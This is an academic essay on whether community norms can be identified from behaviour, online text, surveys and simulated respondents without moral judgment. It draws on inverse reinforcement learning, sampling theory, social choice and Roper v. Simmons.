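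Moral judgment is harder to avoid when somebody has to decide which of a person's preferences deserve to be satisfied. *The view from manywhere* describes the problem in normative economics of deciding whether preferences that vary with context reveal anything about a person's welfare or can be ignored. The designer of a self-driving car faces the same problem if its owner wants to go 65 when he is calm and 75 when he is late. Someone identifying norms doesn't have to choose between these preferences, because she can report that the owner disapproves of going 75 when he is calm and does it anyway when he is late.

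Her moral opinions could still influence her psychological assumptions. If she detests speeding, she may find it easy to believe that speeders secretly agree with her. She can check for this by asking whether she would explain away conduct she approves of just as readily. Drivers who keep to 65 may also be giving in, but to fear of a fine.

### What speech and sanctions add

Drivers also talk, apologise and complain. If a passenger objects to the speed, a driver who says "Sorry, I'm late" probably accepts that he shouldn't be doing 75, while one who asks what the problem is probably doesn't. If drivers who do 75 also support fines for doing 75, haste becomes a more likely explanation than approval. In a comment on Armstrong's essay, Sammy Martin proposes a program that would systematically compare what people do with what they approve of, assuming that the same preferences apply to both but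 some biases affect only one.

Armstrong replies that speech is behaviour too, so the theorem still applies. A program could interpret every apology as a move by a perfectly rational driver who wants to placate his passenger. This is correct, but it only means that the program needs an assumption about sincerity, which is often easier to defend than one about driving. Haste may make a driver speed, but it is unlikely to affect his answers to a confidential questionnaire a week later. Other things, such as vanity, may distort those answers, but his behaviour and his answers are more convincing together because they are unlikely to mislead for the same reason.

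In Armstrong's optimistic scenario, a program given a few labelled examples of biases and preferences can interpret the rest of what people have written about their motives. In his pessimistic scenario, the program can't interpret those writings without already having a concept of preference. NormSage usually identified correctly whether a conversation supported or broke a norm, which is modest evidence for optimism, at least about familiar situations.

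People infer one another's values from behaviour every day. *Humans interpreting humans* observes that someone who turns red, shouts at you and punches you in the face is probably angry with you. *Normative assumptions* adds that people's judgments about one another's motives often agree and seem to help them predict behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, and infer that people must share assumptions that they did not learn from observation alone.

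Shared assumptions can still be wrong, as the Oregon landlords' beliefs about one another were. They also vary between cultures. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. An investigator who relies on her own sense of why people speed may therefore judge drivers' motives accurately in her own culture but not in others.

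Evidence of how someone reached a decision can also help. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice has a very strong poker hand, and Bob can beat it only with two particular cards, but he is betting confidently. Alice stays in. She may want to win his money and think the odds favour her, or she may have the opposite goal of losing to flatter him and think his confidence means he has the cards. If she were a computer program, an investigator could check whether her code estimated Bob's hand from the cards or from his behaviour, but this would work only if the labels in the code meant what they seemed to mean.

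### Which assumptions are enough

Recent research on identifiability (what data can determine in principle) shows how much an investigator has to assume, beyond knowing how people choose, to infer their values. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out a theorem for an investigator who already knows the decision model, the effects of each action and how heavily the person discounts the future. Even then, behaviour determines the reward function only up to a "state-dependent potential". Roughly, the investigator can attach any number to each situation and adjust the rewards for moving between situations to match, without changing what the person would do.

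This matters for norms because disapproving of an action involves more than ranking it below another. If both speeds get the driver to the same place, adding the same amount to R(65) and R(75) leaves his choice unchanged. He may prefer 75 while thinking both speeds acceptable, or choose 65 in thick fog while thinking both reckless. His driving shows which speed he ranks higher, but not whether he thinks either is wrong. Researchers can remove the ambiguity by convention, for instance by setting the reward for one action to zero, but this doesn't reveal which speeds he thinks are wrong.

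*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports a 2022 proof that rewards inferred from watching people in several settings will work in new ones, even when those rewards are not fully determined, if actions have sufficiently different effects across the observed settings. But observing more settings doesn't necessarily solve Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, which arises because the planner is unknown.

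The driver's beliefs may be unknown as well. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies how much uncertainty about an agent's beliefs remains after observing its behaviour. A driver who missed a sign may think the limit is 75 and strongly oppose speeding. The paper works out the range of things an agent might do, given this uncertainty. Similarly, an investigator could report a range, rather than a single figure, for the share of drivers who approve of driving at 75.

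A wrong assumption about how people choose may produce no visible error. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that if people don't choose in the way the method assumes, it still yields a well-defined reward function, which may not be theirs. Some mistakes matter less than others. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that misjudging how reliably someone picks the better option only rescales the rewards. If β is really 2 in the earlier example, the gap between the two speeds is 1 instead of 2, and 75 still comes out ahead. More generally, if a person's behaviour fits rewards slightly different from his real ones, the resulting loss, measured by his real rewards, grows with the square of the difference, so halving the difference cuts the loss to about a quarter. This is reassuring about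 small errors, but mistaking haste for approval reverses the rewards. The analysis also excludes people who never vary their choices, since only the driver's occasional slower trips show how strongly he prefers 75.

*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) accepts Armstrong and Mindermann's result and proposes learning how rewards relate to behaviour from cases where the rewards are known. In the motorway example, researchers could record the speeds of drivers who had said in confidence what speed they thought right, train a program on both speeds, and apply it to drivers they had only filmed. They would no longer need a theory of how haste affects driving, but the filmed drivers would have to resemble those in the study. The method would also depend on what the drivers in the study had said about themselves.

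## Evidence of community values in conversation, media and scholarship

A confidential questionnaire can reveal what drivers think of their own speed, but programs that identify norms seldom have such answers and mostly use text that people wrote for other reasons. Davis points out that the moral beliefs people hold, profess and act on may differ, and text records mainly what they profess. Premise (3) therefore depends on whether an investigator can work out what a whole community thinks and expects from what some people have said in conversation, in the news or in scholarly work.

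### Conversation

People enforce norms by talking to one another, so conversation can show a norm being enforced. Mel's rebuke and Dan's apology are better evidence of a rule, in Hart's sense, than their answers to a questionnaire would be.

Most such exchanges leave no record. Residents who would never criticise a neighbour on a public board may do so in the car home from a funeral. People also rarely state what everyone already knows, which the computer scientists Jonathan Gordon and Benjamin Van Durme called "reporting bias" in a 2013 paper. In the large collection of text they examined, "murdered" appeared more often than "breathed", although people breathe all the time and murder is rare. A program that ranked norms by how often people mentioned them might place rules about leaf blowers above the rule against hitting mourners.

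On online platforms, most users say little or nothing. According to Axios' *Only half of TikTok users actually post on the platform, report finds* (2024), a Pew survey from August 2023 found that a quarter of American adults on TikTok made 98 per cent of its public videos. Even fewer people post often about political or social issues, the topics that matter most here. An older survey, Pew Research Center's *70% of U.S. social media users never or rarely post or share*, put the share at 9 per cent. The silent group may be growing. When Morning Consult (2025) polled American social media users in May 2025, 28 per cent said they were posting less than they had a year earlier, and 21 per cent said more.

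Those who do post contribute very unequally. *Disproportionate Voices* (Kim and Noh, 2025) analyses 260 million comments that about 6.2 million people left on Naver News, South Korea's largest news aggregator, between 2008 and 2020. The most active tenth of commenters wrote 50 per cent of the comments, and the least active half wrote 15 per cent. The imbalance was greatest for political news, and it grew with a story's popularity and during presidential elections. *Persistent Structural Inequality of Online Interactions Across Platforms* (Pecile, Di Martino and colleagues, 2026) reports similar inequality on X, YouTube and Gab, a network with much looser moderation. The inequality changed little over the periods studied, so an investigator can't expect to remove it by collecting posts for longer.

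The comments that reveal norms come from an even smaller group. *Tu crois que c'est vrai ?* (2025) examines how Facebook users respond to false news. Of 294,988 commenters, only 7.1 per cent challenged what others were saying, and nearly 84 per cent of those did so only once. A program that looks for rebukes, as the procedure for Dan's thread does, would learn a community's norms from a small minority of its members.

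Unequal posting can bias the result because heavy posters often think differently from everyone else. If they didn't, a program could count each author once and lose only some precision. Kim and Noh found that frequent commenters were more likely to post hostile content. In *Shifts in U.S. Social Media Use, 2020–2024*, Törnberg (2025) used American election surveys from 2020 and 2024 and found that the most partisan users were also the most active. Over those four years, posting on Twitter (now X) swung by nearly 50 percentage points from Democrats to Republicans. A program that compared posts from the two years might report a large change in American values when much of the change was in who was posting.

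Adding more platforms helps only if the investigator knows who uses each. *Platform Sorting Drives Ideological Fragmentation in the Social Media Ecosystem* (2026) presents evidence that users sort themselves across platforms by ideology. A platform can therefore become less divided while the wider public does not, for example because people who disagreed have left. In general, online conversation makes a community look angrier, more partisan and more divided than it is, and contains little about norms that nobody disputes.

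### News media

News reports are useful evidence of which breaches shock people. An editor who puts the graveside video on the front page expects readers to find it outrageous, and an editor who is often wrong about this will lose readers. Reports also cover events that nobody on the message board mentions.

News reports leave out the hundreds of burials that nobody filmed. Editors want new stories, and they have a commercial reason to choose negative ones. Claire Robertson and colleagues showed this in "Negativity Drives Online News Consumption" (2023), using experiments in which the website Upworthy had shown readers different headlines for the same story. Each additional negative word in a headline of average length raised the click-through rate by 2.3 per cent. Conflict also makes a better story than agreement. A reporter covering the argument on the message board would probably quote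 one person from each side, although 62 people objected to filming burials and 9 didn't. A program that counted quotations would then find an even split.

Reports may also give a striking number without the total needed to interpret it. Knowledge at Wharton's *What public discourse gets wrong about social media misinformation* cites Facebook's announcement that posts by Russian trolls had reached as many as 126 million Americans before the 2016 election. Those posts made up about 0.004 per cent of what Americans saw in their news feeds. Breaches of a norm can also look common when a report counts them without giving the total.

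A newspaper may reflect the values of its readers or of its owner. In "What Drives Media Slant?" (2010), the economists Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro measured the political slant of American daily newspapers by how often they used phrases typical of Republicans or Democrats in Congress. Readers' preferences accounted for about a fifth of the variation in slant, and the owner's identity for far less. Owners seem to matter more in local television. In "Local News and National Politics" (2019), Gregory Martin and Joshua McCrain found that stations bought by the Sinclair group in 2017 moved to the right and increased their coverage of national politics, relative to other stations in the same markets.

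The influence of readers or owners on local media can mislead an investigator. If a county paper follows its readers' views, it is poor evidence of what other residents think. If an owner distributes the same commentary to stations in fifty towns, a program may count it as agreement among fifty towns.

### Scholarship

Scholars often set out to establish what a community thinks, which reporters and people posting online rarely do. Scholars can spend years among its members, explain their methods, and record norms that members never put into words for one another, as Evans-Pritchard did with the Azande.

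But scholars study some communities far more than others. The psychologist Jeffrey Arnett reported in "The Neglected 95%" (2008) that 96 per cent of the people studied in leading psychology journals came from Western industrialised countries, which had 12 per cent of the world's population. Few scholars will write about the judge's county. Those who do will be highly educated, often from elsewhere, and more likely to publish on customs that puzzle them than on customs they share.

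Scholarship is also slow. Kim and Noh's paper appeared in 2025, but the latest comments in its data date from September 2020. A five-year delay matters far more for a rule about using phones at the table than for a rule about burial.

A greater difficulty is that scholars mix their observations with their interpretations. In *Toward a Jurisprudence of Social Values*, Greenstein (2015) describes driving 70 miles per hour in a 65 zone past a police officer who pointed a radar gun at him and did nothing. He asks whether the officer was ignoring the law, using her discretion, or applying a limit that really includes some leeway. He thinks the first answer can probably be ruled out, because the way people drive suggests that the community does not see such leniency as lawless. Greenstein stresses that this is an empirical question and that he has no data on it. A program that extracted his conclusion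 without this caveat would record a law professor's reasonable guess as an expert finding about American values.

Even long fieldwork can leave the interpretation of a community's norms in dispute. In Coming of Age in Samoa (1928), the anthropologist Margaret Mead described Samoan adolescents as relaxed about sex before marriage. Derek Freeman, who had also lived in Samoa, argued in 1983 that Samoans greatly prized virginity and that Mead was badly mistaken. Other anthropologists then disputed Freeman's evidence. A program could count how many later authors sided with each of them, but that would measure opinion among anthropologists rather than Samoan norms. Scholarship also tends to make norms look older, more distinctive and more coherent than they seem to the community's members.

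### When members are wrong about one another

Even the words that do reach the investigator may not match people's opinions. One cause is pluralistic ignorance, the mistake that sustained the town's bus queue. People who wrongly believe that most others accept a norm may keep quiet about their own doubts about it or even defend it.

The psychologists Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller described a pattern of this kind at Princeton in "Pluralistic Ignorance and Alcohol Use on Campus" (1993). In their first study, 132 undergraduates rated how comfortable they were with students' drinking habits, from 1 (not at all) to 11 (very), and how comfortable they thought the average student was. The mean rating was about 5.3 for their own comfort and about 7.0 for the average student's. If they had judged one another correctly, the two figures should have been nearly equal. In another study, Prentice and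 Miller questioned second-year students early in the autumn term and again near its end. The men's own attitudes had moved towards the norm they had imagined, but the women's had not.

Some of the gap in the first study may have come from students who understated their own comfort to look sensible. A later experiment, reported in "Misperceived Social Norms" (2020), gave people stronger reasons to answer accurately. The economists Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott recruited 500 young married men in Riyadh. Saudi custom usually gave husbands the final say on whether their wives took a job. The men came to sessions of about 30 people from the same part of the city and stated privately whether women should be allowed to work outside the home. They then guessed how many of the others in the room had said yes, with a prize for the closest guess. The average guess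 was 63 per cent, but 87 per cent had said yes, and about three-quarters of the men guessed too low.

The economists then told a randomly chosen half of the men the true figure for their session. Every man could choose between a gift card and signing his wife up for a job-matching service. Among the men who were not told the figure, 23 per cent chose the service, compared with 32 per cent of those who were. Three to five months later, 16 per cent of the informed men's wives had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6 per cent of the others. Any effect on how many wives were working was too small to be statistically clear. That men chose the service is some evidence that their support was sincere, since they gave up the gift card to do so.

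The average man still expected a majority to agree with him, so this was not the extreme form of pluralistic ignorance. But the mistake was large enough to change what some men did.

More text cannot correct an error of this kind. Suppose that 80 per cent of the residents of North County privately think it wrong to film burials, and that only 20 per cent do in South County. In both counties, nearly everybody assumes that the neighbours object, so 95 per cent of the posts about filming condemn it. A program has posts from one of the counties and must work out which. After each post that condemns filming, it should update as follows:

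new odds of North = old odds of North × (0.95 / 0.95)

The fraction is 1, so the odds stay the same after one post or a million. If the figures were 0.95 and 0.90, a large number of posts would separate the counties. But the program could use this difference only if it had data on how often people in each county concealed their opinions. The posts alone wouldn't provide that data, so somebody would have to ask residents in confidence.

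As with the bus queue, the posts may still be good evidence of a norm in Bicchieri's sense. The program's output for South County is wrong only if it also includes the claim that most residents privately think filming is wrong.

Unequal posting can itself produce such mistakes. *Americans overestimate how many social media users post harmful content* (Lee, Neumann and colleagues, 2025) reports three studies with 1,090 Americans, who greatly overestimated how many users posted such content. According to *Americans systematically overestimate how many social media users contribute to harmful online behavior* (Hedrih, 2026), participants thought that 43 per cent of Reddit users posted severely toxic comments and that 47 per cent of Facebook users shared false news. The true figures were between 3 and 8.5 per cent. The participants made the same mistake as a program that treats posts as a fair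 sample of people. If they keep quiet because they wrongly think their neighbours are hostile, the record will become even more misleading.

### After a verdict is published

Learning what others think can also change a person's own opinion, as may have happened to the men at Princeton. Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*. They collected 135 dilemmas and 54,827 reader verdicts on them from one of the Reddit forums that Social Chemistry used, where readers say who was in the wrong. They calculated how the verdicts on each dilemma were split and what proportion of the comments on each side sounded certain.

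They then gave two of the dilemmas to each of 2,159 paid participants, who stated a verdict and how confident they were. Next, participants saw the split, the certainty of each side, both, or neither (in which case they did an unrelated task), and then answered again. They saw no arguments. Chen and colleagues counted a judgment as weakened if the participant changed the verdict or lost confidence, and as strengthened if the participant kept the verdict and gained confidence.

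| What participants saw | Weakened (%) | Strengthened (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about other people's views | 5.3 | 8.6 |
| How certain each side was | 10.6 | 25.6 |
| How the verdicts were split | 15.9 | 25.9 |
| Both | 12.1 | 20.9 |

(The last column leaves out judgments that participants already held with full confidence.)

The changes tended to favour the majority. Among participants who saw only the split, 27.3 per cent of judgments weakened when most Reddit users disagreed, compared with 7.9 per cent when most agreed. When participants also saw the split, their judgments weakened less often if people on their own side sounded certain, but the certainty of the other side made no clear difference. People in a minority may therefore keep their views if others on their side sound certain, even when they can see that most people disagree.

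Once a report on a community's norms is published, later evidence of those norms is partly a result of the report. Suppose the county announces that 87 per cent of residents object to filming burials, a figure based on 71 people who chose to post. Some residents who saw no harm in filming may begin to doubt themselves, and some who objected may become surer. A survey a year later could then come closer to 87 per cent than one taken before the announcement, even if the original figure was much too high. The later survey would not be independent confirmation of that figure, because the announcement would have influenced the answers.

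The size of this effect outside the experiment is unknown. Participants answered again immediately, most of them spoke English as their main language, and the displays were much simpler than a real comment page. Investigators can limit the problem by asking residents whether they have seen the earlier finding, or by comparing the county with similar counties where nobody published a finding.

Platforms display users' judgments as they come in. Chen and colleagues counted comments rather than Reddit's votes partly because votes tend to go to the side that is already ahead. ValueScope derives its approval curves from such votes. Counting comments only partly solves the problem, since people can often read earlier comments before writing their own.

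### Text that AI wrote

An investigator who reads recent text must also ask whether a person wrote it. Weixin Liang and colleagues, in "The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society" (2025), estimated that by late 2024 language models had helped to write about 18 per cent of the text in American consumers' complaints about financial products and up to 24 per cent of the text in corporate press releases. Dmitry Kobak and colleagues estimated that authors had used such models on at least 13.5 per cent of biomedical abstracts from 2024. Both teams based their estimates on shifts in word frequency across whole collections. This method works much less well on a single text, so a program can't simply delete what the models wrote.

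Much of this text still expresses someone's opinion. A resident who asks a chatbot to tidy up her complaint about the video does object to it, although the chatbot may change "a bit off" to "deeply disrespectful". An account that a chatbot runs by itself expresses no resident's view, and one person can run hundreds of them. Counting each account once helps with talkative humans, but not with these accounts. Patterns of activity don't necessarily reveal them either. *Emergence of Fragility in LLM-based Social Networks* (2026) reports that a small, very active minority dominates posting on Moltbook, the network of AI agents discussed earlier, much as on human platforms.

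Davis foresaw a related problem with replacing judges with machines. A machine that predicts how human judges would rule needs a stock of human rulings, and without new ones, the old rulings would become less and less relevant to new cases. Similarly, a program that learns a county's norms from text generated by other programs will tend to repeat whatever was common when those programs were trained, and will be slow to reflect changes in residents' views.

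### Simulated respondents

Some researchers deliberately replace survey respondents with language models. To simulate respondents in the judge's county, a researcher might invent 1,000 residents whose ages, incomes and education match the census, prompt a model to answer a survey question as each of them, and add up the answers. In a more elaborate version, the prompt includes a real person's earlier answers or an interview with that person, and researchers call the result a digital twin. A third method trains the model further on past survey results.

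Some of the best results come from "Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People" (2024), in which Joon Sung Park and colleagues built digital twins of 1,052 Americans from two-hour interviews. The twins predicted people's answers to a standard social survey 85 per cent as accurately as the same people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. But this method requires long interviews, in which researchers could ask residents directly about a norm, such as whether filming funerals is acceptable.

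A broader test, "A Mega-Study of Digital Twins" (2025) by Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues, was less encouraging. It compared Americans with their digital twins in 19 new studies covering 164 outcomes. The average correlation between a person's answer and the twin's was only about 0.2, and the twins' answers varied less than people's did. Adding detailed information about individuals helped predict how people would differ from one another, but it hardly improved predictions of the group's average, which a norm report needs. The twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics, so a simulated survey would be least reliable for the residents whom other sources are also likely to miss.

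Models can misrepresent a group even when the prompt names it. In a 2025 paper, Angelina Wang, Jamie Morgenstern and John Dickerson compared four models with 3,200 people across 16 demographic identities. When they asked a model to answer as a member of a group, its answers were often closer to what outsiders imagined members would say than to what members said. The researchers attribute this partly to the training text. Writers rarely state their own identity, so much of the text that links a group to an opinion comes from people writing about the group. The models also made members of a group sound too much alike. If a model did the same with the county's residents, it could present a 55 to 45 split as near unanimity.

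Cultural differences also make simulation difficult. Yong Cao and colleagues (2025) trained language models on country-level results from international surveys of values to predict how answers were distributed in each country. This worked much better than prompting alone, even for countries and questions absent from the training data. Yet even the best models were still inaccurate, especially on new questions. This is a serious limitation, because simulations are most appealing for questions that real people have not yet been asked.

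Small changes in wording can matter too. Jens Rupprecht and colleagues (2025) ran more than 167,000 simulated interviews with nine language models, varying the phrasing of World Values Survey questions and the order of the answers. The models tended to favour the last option. Order also affects people's answers, and researchers can shuffle the options in both cases. But they can't assume that a model will react to a new wording as people would.

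Newer models have replaced the ones in these tests, so some of the scores are probably out of date. Two problems seem likely to persist in newer models. Increasing the number of simulated residents from 1,000 to 100,000 makes the estimate of the model's answers more precise without improving the estimate of what the county thinks. A model trained on public text also has no obvious way to infer what people conceal in public. A good test would use the two questions that Bursztyn and his colleagues asked, about one's own view and about other people's, on a topic where researchers had collected confidential answers but not yet published them. If the results were already public, the model might have been trained on them.

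### Surveys and deliberation as checks

The usual check on all of this is a probability survey, in which every member of the population has a known chance of selection. This matters more than the number of answers. The statistician Xiao-Li Meng explained why in "Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data" (2018), using an identity that gives the error of any average taken from part of a population:

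error = r × √((N − n) / n) × s

Here N is the size of the population, n is the number of people counted, s is the spread of opinion (0.5 if people are evenly split on a yes-or-no question), and r is the correlation between being counted and holding the opinion. Suppose a county has 100,000 adults, half of whom object to filming burials. If 20,000 of them post and r is only 0.1, the error is 0.1 × 2 × 0.5, or 10 percentage points, so 60 per cent of the posters object. Processing every post these people write would not reduce this error. Random selection keeps r close to zero, and a random sample of 1,000 adults would usually come within about 3 points of the true figure.

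Valerie Bradley and colleagues (2021) compared American surveys about COVID-19 vaccination with official records. A survey that recruited through Facebook received about 250,000 responses a week but overestimated the share of adults with a first dose by 17 percentage points in May 2021. An Ipsos survey with about 1,000 responses and more careful recruitment was much closer to the official figure.

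Real surveys fall short of the ideal because most people decline to take part. Response rates to Pew's telephone polls fell from 36 per cent in 1997 to 6 per cent in 2018. Weighting the answers by traits such as age and education corrects for differences the pollster knows about, but people who answer may differ from those who don't in other ways. Surveys that anyone can join online can also be answered by machines. Sean Westwood (2025) built a machine respondent that passed 99.8 per cent of the checks meant to catch inattentive participants. Pollsters who recruit people by post at randomly chosen addresses are better protected against machine respondents.

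Unlike ordinary text, a survey can also detect pluralistic ignorance, if it asks people in confidence both what they think and what they believe others think. When respondents may not trust that their answers are confidential, a researcher can use a list experiment. She gives one group four harmless statements and a second group the same four plus a sensitive one, and asks only how many each person agrees with. If the averages are 2.1 and 2.9, about 80 per cent agree with the sensitive statement, although nobody has said whether they personally do.

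Structured deliberation shows what people think after they have heard one another out. In a deliberative poll, a method developed by the political scientist James Fishkin, a random sample of people fill in a questionnaire, read balanced briefing papers, talk in small moderated groups, question experts, and then fill in the questionnaire again. More than 500 American voters did this over a long weekend in 2019, and on several issues the two parties' supporters ended up much closer together than those in a comparison group that had not taken part. Reporting the second set of answers as what the community thinks now would be a mistake, since almost none of its members took part.

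Deliberation is more useful for finding out whether a norm depends on a misunderstanding. If residents of South County discovered in discussion that few of them minded filming, they might stop condemning it. Similarly, Christine Schroeder and Prentice found in 1998 that first-year students at Princeton who had discussed their misperceptions of one another's views on alcohol reported drinking less several months later than students who had discussed individual decisions. But discussion also puts pressure on people to agree, and somebody has to decide which briefing papers are balanced. A survey is therefore the better check on a report of current norms, and deliberation can then help explain those norms.

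### Which problems better sampling can solve

Many of the difficulties with text are ordinary sampling problems. Silent users, partisan posters, missing platforms, and regions that scholars have neglected all distort the result by making the sample unrepresentative. Once someone has decided whose views ought to count, a good probability sample can largely correct this, and an investigator can estimate the remaining error without having any opinion about the norms being studied, such as those for funerals. AI-run accounts are also a sampling problem, provided she can exclude them by contacting real people.

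A program that had every public word spoken in South County would have no sampling error, but insincere speech would still make it wrong about what residents privately think. To correct this, researchers need to ask residents in a different way. Even a perfect sample taken after a report is published may include opinions that the report helped to form. Scholarship mixes observation with interpretation, so researchers need to go back to the scholar's field notes or to the community itself.

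Unstated norms are the hardest to identify, because a survey covers only what somebody thought to ask. Text can suggest further questions. Dan's thread might prompt an investigator to ask about filming burials, and a novel or a guide for newcomers might suggest rules that residents never discuss. She could then ask a random sample about each. Premise (3) is plausible for an investigator who can do this, but much less plausible for a program that has only the text.

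## Choosing whom to count, what to measure and how to combine answers

An investigator who can question a random sample of residents in confidence can learn roughly what they think and what they expect of one another. According to premise (4), turning such data into a finding requires no moral choice. To separate this claim from problems of evidence, suppose everyone in a town has answered all her questions honestly. She still has to combine a thousand answers into one statement about the town.

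### Baum's three decisions

Some AI researchers have proposed building systems that act on the combined ethical views of society, partly so that designers don't have to choose ethical principles themselves. Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that this hope fails because society has no single combined view. It has many, and which one a system finds depends on three decisions:

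- standing: whose views to include
- measurement: how to find out what each of those people thinks
- aggregation: how to combine their views into one

About a quarter of the world's people are under 15, and leaving them out could bias the result, for example because young people tend to be more accepting of gay and transgender people. Baum also considers psychopaths, future generations, farm animals and AI systems, and notes that AI systems could outvote everybody else if each copy had a vote. Some of these groups don't need to be counted when the task is only to report norms. A cow has an interest in how a machine runs a farm, but it holds no norms about farming, and neither do people who don't exist yet. Children do hold norms, and a twelve-year-old can object to queue-jumping as strongly as an adult.

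On measurement, Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how people value future gains and losses compared with present ones. The discount rates ranged from −6 per cent, meaning the future matters more than the present, to infinity, meaning the future doesn't matter at all. Part of this range reflects what people were valuing, such as money or health, but much of it seems to come from the measuring procedure. Baum also imagines an environmentalist who drives fast. Her car would hurry if it learned from her driving, but save fuel if it learned from her answers to a questionnaire. The designer's choice of method therefore also determines whether the car favours the driver's convenience or cleaner air for everyone else.

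A norm report can record both facts, as it can for the driver who speeds when he is late. The report's definition of a norm then mostly determines what to measure, but the choice of how to combine answers is harder to avoid.

### One town, four results

Suppose the town has 600 newcomers and 400 long-term residents. Forty per cent of the newcomers (240 people) and 80 per cent of the long-term residents (320 people) think noisy building work on Sundays is wrong, and everyone knows these figures. On Brennan and his co-authors' account, the only thing left to decide is whether a "significant proportion" of the town objects.

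| Method of counting | Objectors (%) | Norm if a majority is enough? | Norm if two-thirds must object? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each resident counts once | 56 | Yes | No |
| The two groups weigh equally | 60 | Yes | No |
| Only long-term residents count | 80 | Yes | Yes |
| Each post counts once | 45 | No | No |

The arithmetic is right in every row. The equal weighting resembles the US Senate, where each state has two seats regardless of population. The last row assumes that everyone posts their real opinion on the town's message board but newcomers post five times as often, so 1,520 of 3,400 posts express an objection. Baum calls this sort of rule "vote early and often". His example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from the Twitter users who talked to it and picked up vulgarities from a vocal minority.

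All four results come from one formula. If w is the share of the total weight that goes to long-term residents, then

percentage objecting = 40 + 40w

A majority objects whenever w is above 1/4, but two-thirds object only when w is above 2/3. An investigator who is free to choose both w and the threshold can therefore report that a norm exists or that it doesn't, without changing any answers.

Her choice of weights would matter much less in a town where most people agreed. A weighted average always lies between the lowest group's figure and the highest, so if 85 per cent of newcomers and 95 per cent of long-term residents objected, the total would be at least 85 per cent however she weighted the two groups. Checking whether a finding holds under every reasonable weighting is useful, but the result depends on how she divides the town into groups. If she counted the town's 30 builders as a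 separate group, she might find that none of them objected, and giving them enough weight would then bring the total below 85 per cent.

Some questions have no majority answer at all. Suppose the town could allow Sunday building all day, only in the afternoon, or never, and that its residents fall into three equal camps:

- The first wants a complete ban, or failing that, afternoons only.
- The second wants afternoons only, or failing that, no restriction.
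- The third wants no restriction, but would take a complete ban over a half-day rule that neighbours would argue about.

Two of the three camps prefer a ban to afternoons only, two prefer afternoons only to no restriction, and two prefer no restriction to a ban. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in 1785. One possible solution is to ask how strongly people feel, but Baum points out that this requires comparing the strength of different people's feelings, and that some people hold values they refuse to trade against anything. The paradox is a serious problem for a machine that has to act on the result, but a smaller one for a norm report, which can list the three rankings without combining them.

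A program also can't settle whom to count by asking the residents, because the answer can depend on which residents it asks. Suppose newcomers make up 60 per cent of a town and all think every resident should count, while the long-term residents all think only they should. A poll of the whole town would favour counting everyone, but a poll of long-term residents would unanimously favour leaving the newcomers out. Baum gives the example of women's suffrage, which women first obtained when men voted for it. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) agrees that social choice, the theory of combining individual views into group decisions, seems unable to settle such questions. It also discusses reaching shared principles through voting, discussion and civic engagement, but holding a vote also requires deciding who can vote.

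Facts about the community can sometimes settle whom to count. On Bicchieri's definition, people conform because of what they believe certain others do and expect, and an investigator can find out who those others are. Perhaps newcomers care a great deal about long-term residents' good opinion, but long-term residents don't care about theirs. The figure of 80 per cent would then explain why nobody drills on Sundays, although most newcomers wouldn't mind. She might also discover how far the number of objectors could fall before people started drilling. Both findings would be empirical, and she could report them even if she thought the newcomers far too deferential. But they wouldn't help a court decide whose opinion ought to count, because they show only whose opinion has influence in the town.

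### Counting states in *Roper v. Simmons*

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Roper v. Simmons* (2005) is a real dispute over whom to count, with lives at stake. Christopher Simmons was 17 when he murdered a woman in Missouri, and the trial judge sentenced him to death. The constitution forbids cruel and unusual punishments, and the Court interprets those words by "the evolving standards of decency that mark the progress of a maturing society". It looked for evidence of those standards in the laws of the 50 states, which an appendix to the opinion lists individually:

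| Law in 2005 | States |
|---|---|
| No death penalty | 12 |
| Death penalty, but only for crimes committed at 18 or over | 18 |
| Death penalty with no express minimum age | 13 |
| Death penalty with a minimum age of 16 or 17 | 7 |

Justice Kennedy, writing for five of the nine justices, added the first two rows and found that 30 of 50 states, or 60 per cent, prohibited executing people for crimes they committed as juveniles. Justice Scalia, in a dissent that two colleagues joined, counted only the 38 states with a death penalty, of which 18, or 47 per cent, prohibited such executions.

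Kennedy counted the 12 states that barred all executions because, he reasoned, they had necessarily judged death to be the wrong punishment for juveniles as well. Scalia answered that those states had never considered whether young offenders deserve special treatment. Counting them, he wrote, was like including the Amish in a consumer poll about electric cars. He added that all 12 allowed courts to try 16- and 17-year-olds as adults for other crimes, and that the Court had never counted such states in a case about limits on the death penalty.

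Both counts are accurate, but they measure different things. Kennedy's shows how many states refuse to execute juvenile offenders, and Scalia's shows how many of the states with the death penalty exempt them. Similarly, every vegetarian refuses veal, but a poll that includes vegetarians is a poor guide to whether meat-eaters think calves deserve special protection. Nobody can tell from the appendix which count matters under the constitution. That depends on legal interpretation and, on some of the theories of law described earlier, partly on moral judgment.

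The choice of denominator affected whether a majority of states opposed the punishment, but opposition had grown on either count. In 1989, when the Court upheld the same punishment, the figures were 25 of 50 states by Kennedy's method and 12 of 37 by Scalia's. The justices also agreed on some debatable choices. They treated a state's laws as a measure of its people's attitudes, and they gave each state the same weight, although California had about seventy times as many people as Wyoming.

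The justices did not agree on a threshold. Kennedy named none, and the 60 per cent of states he relied on would fall short of two-thirds. Scalia argued that earlier cases had required overwhelming opposition, and that the Court had hesitated in 1982 even when 78 per cent of death-penalty states prohibited the punishment. Justice O'Connor, who dissented separately, accepted the figure of 30 states but wanted "a clearer showing" of consensus, partly because seven states had expressly set the minimum age at 16 or 17. She also wrote that as a legislator she would be inclined to support a minimum age of 18. She thus separated her own preference from her judgment that the country had not clearly adopted the rule, as the descriptive view requires.

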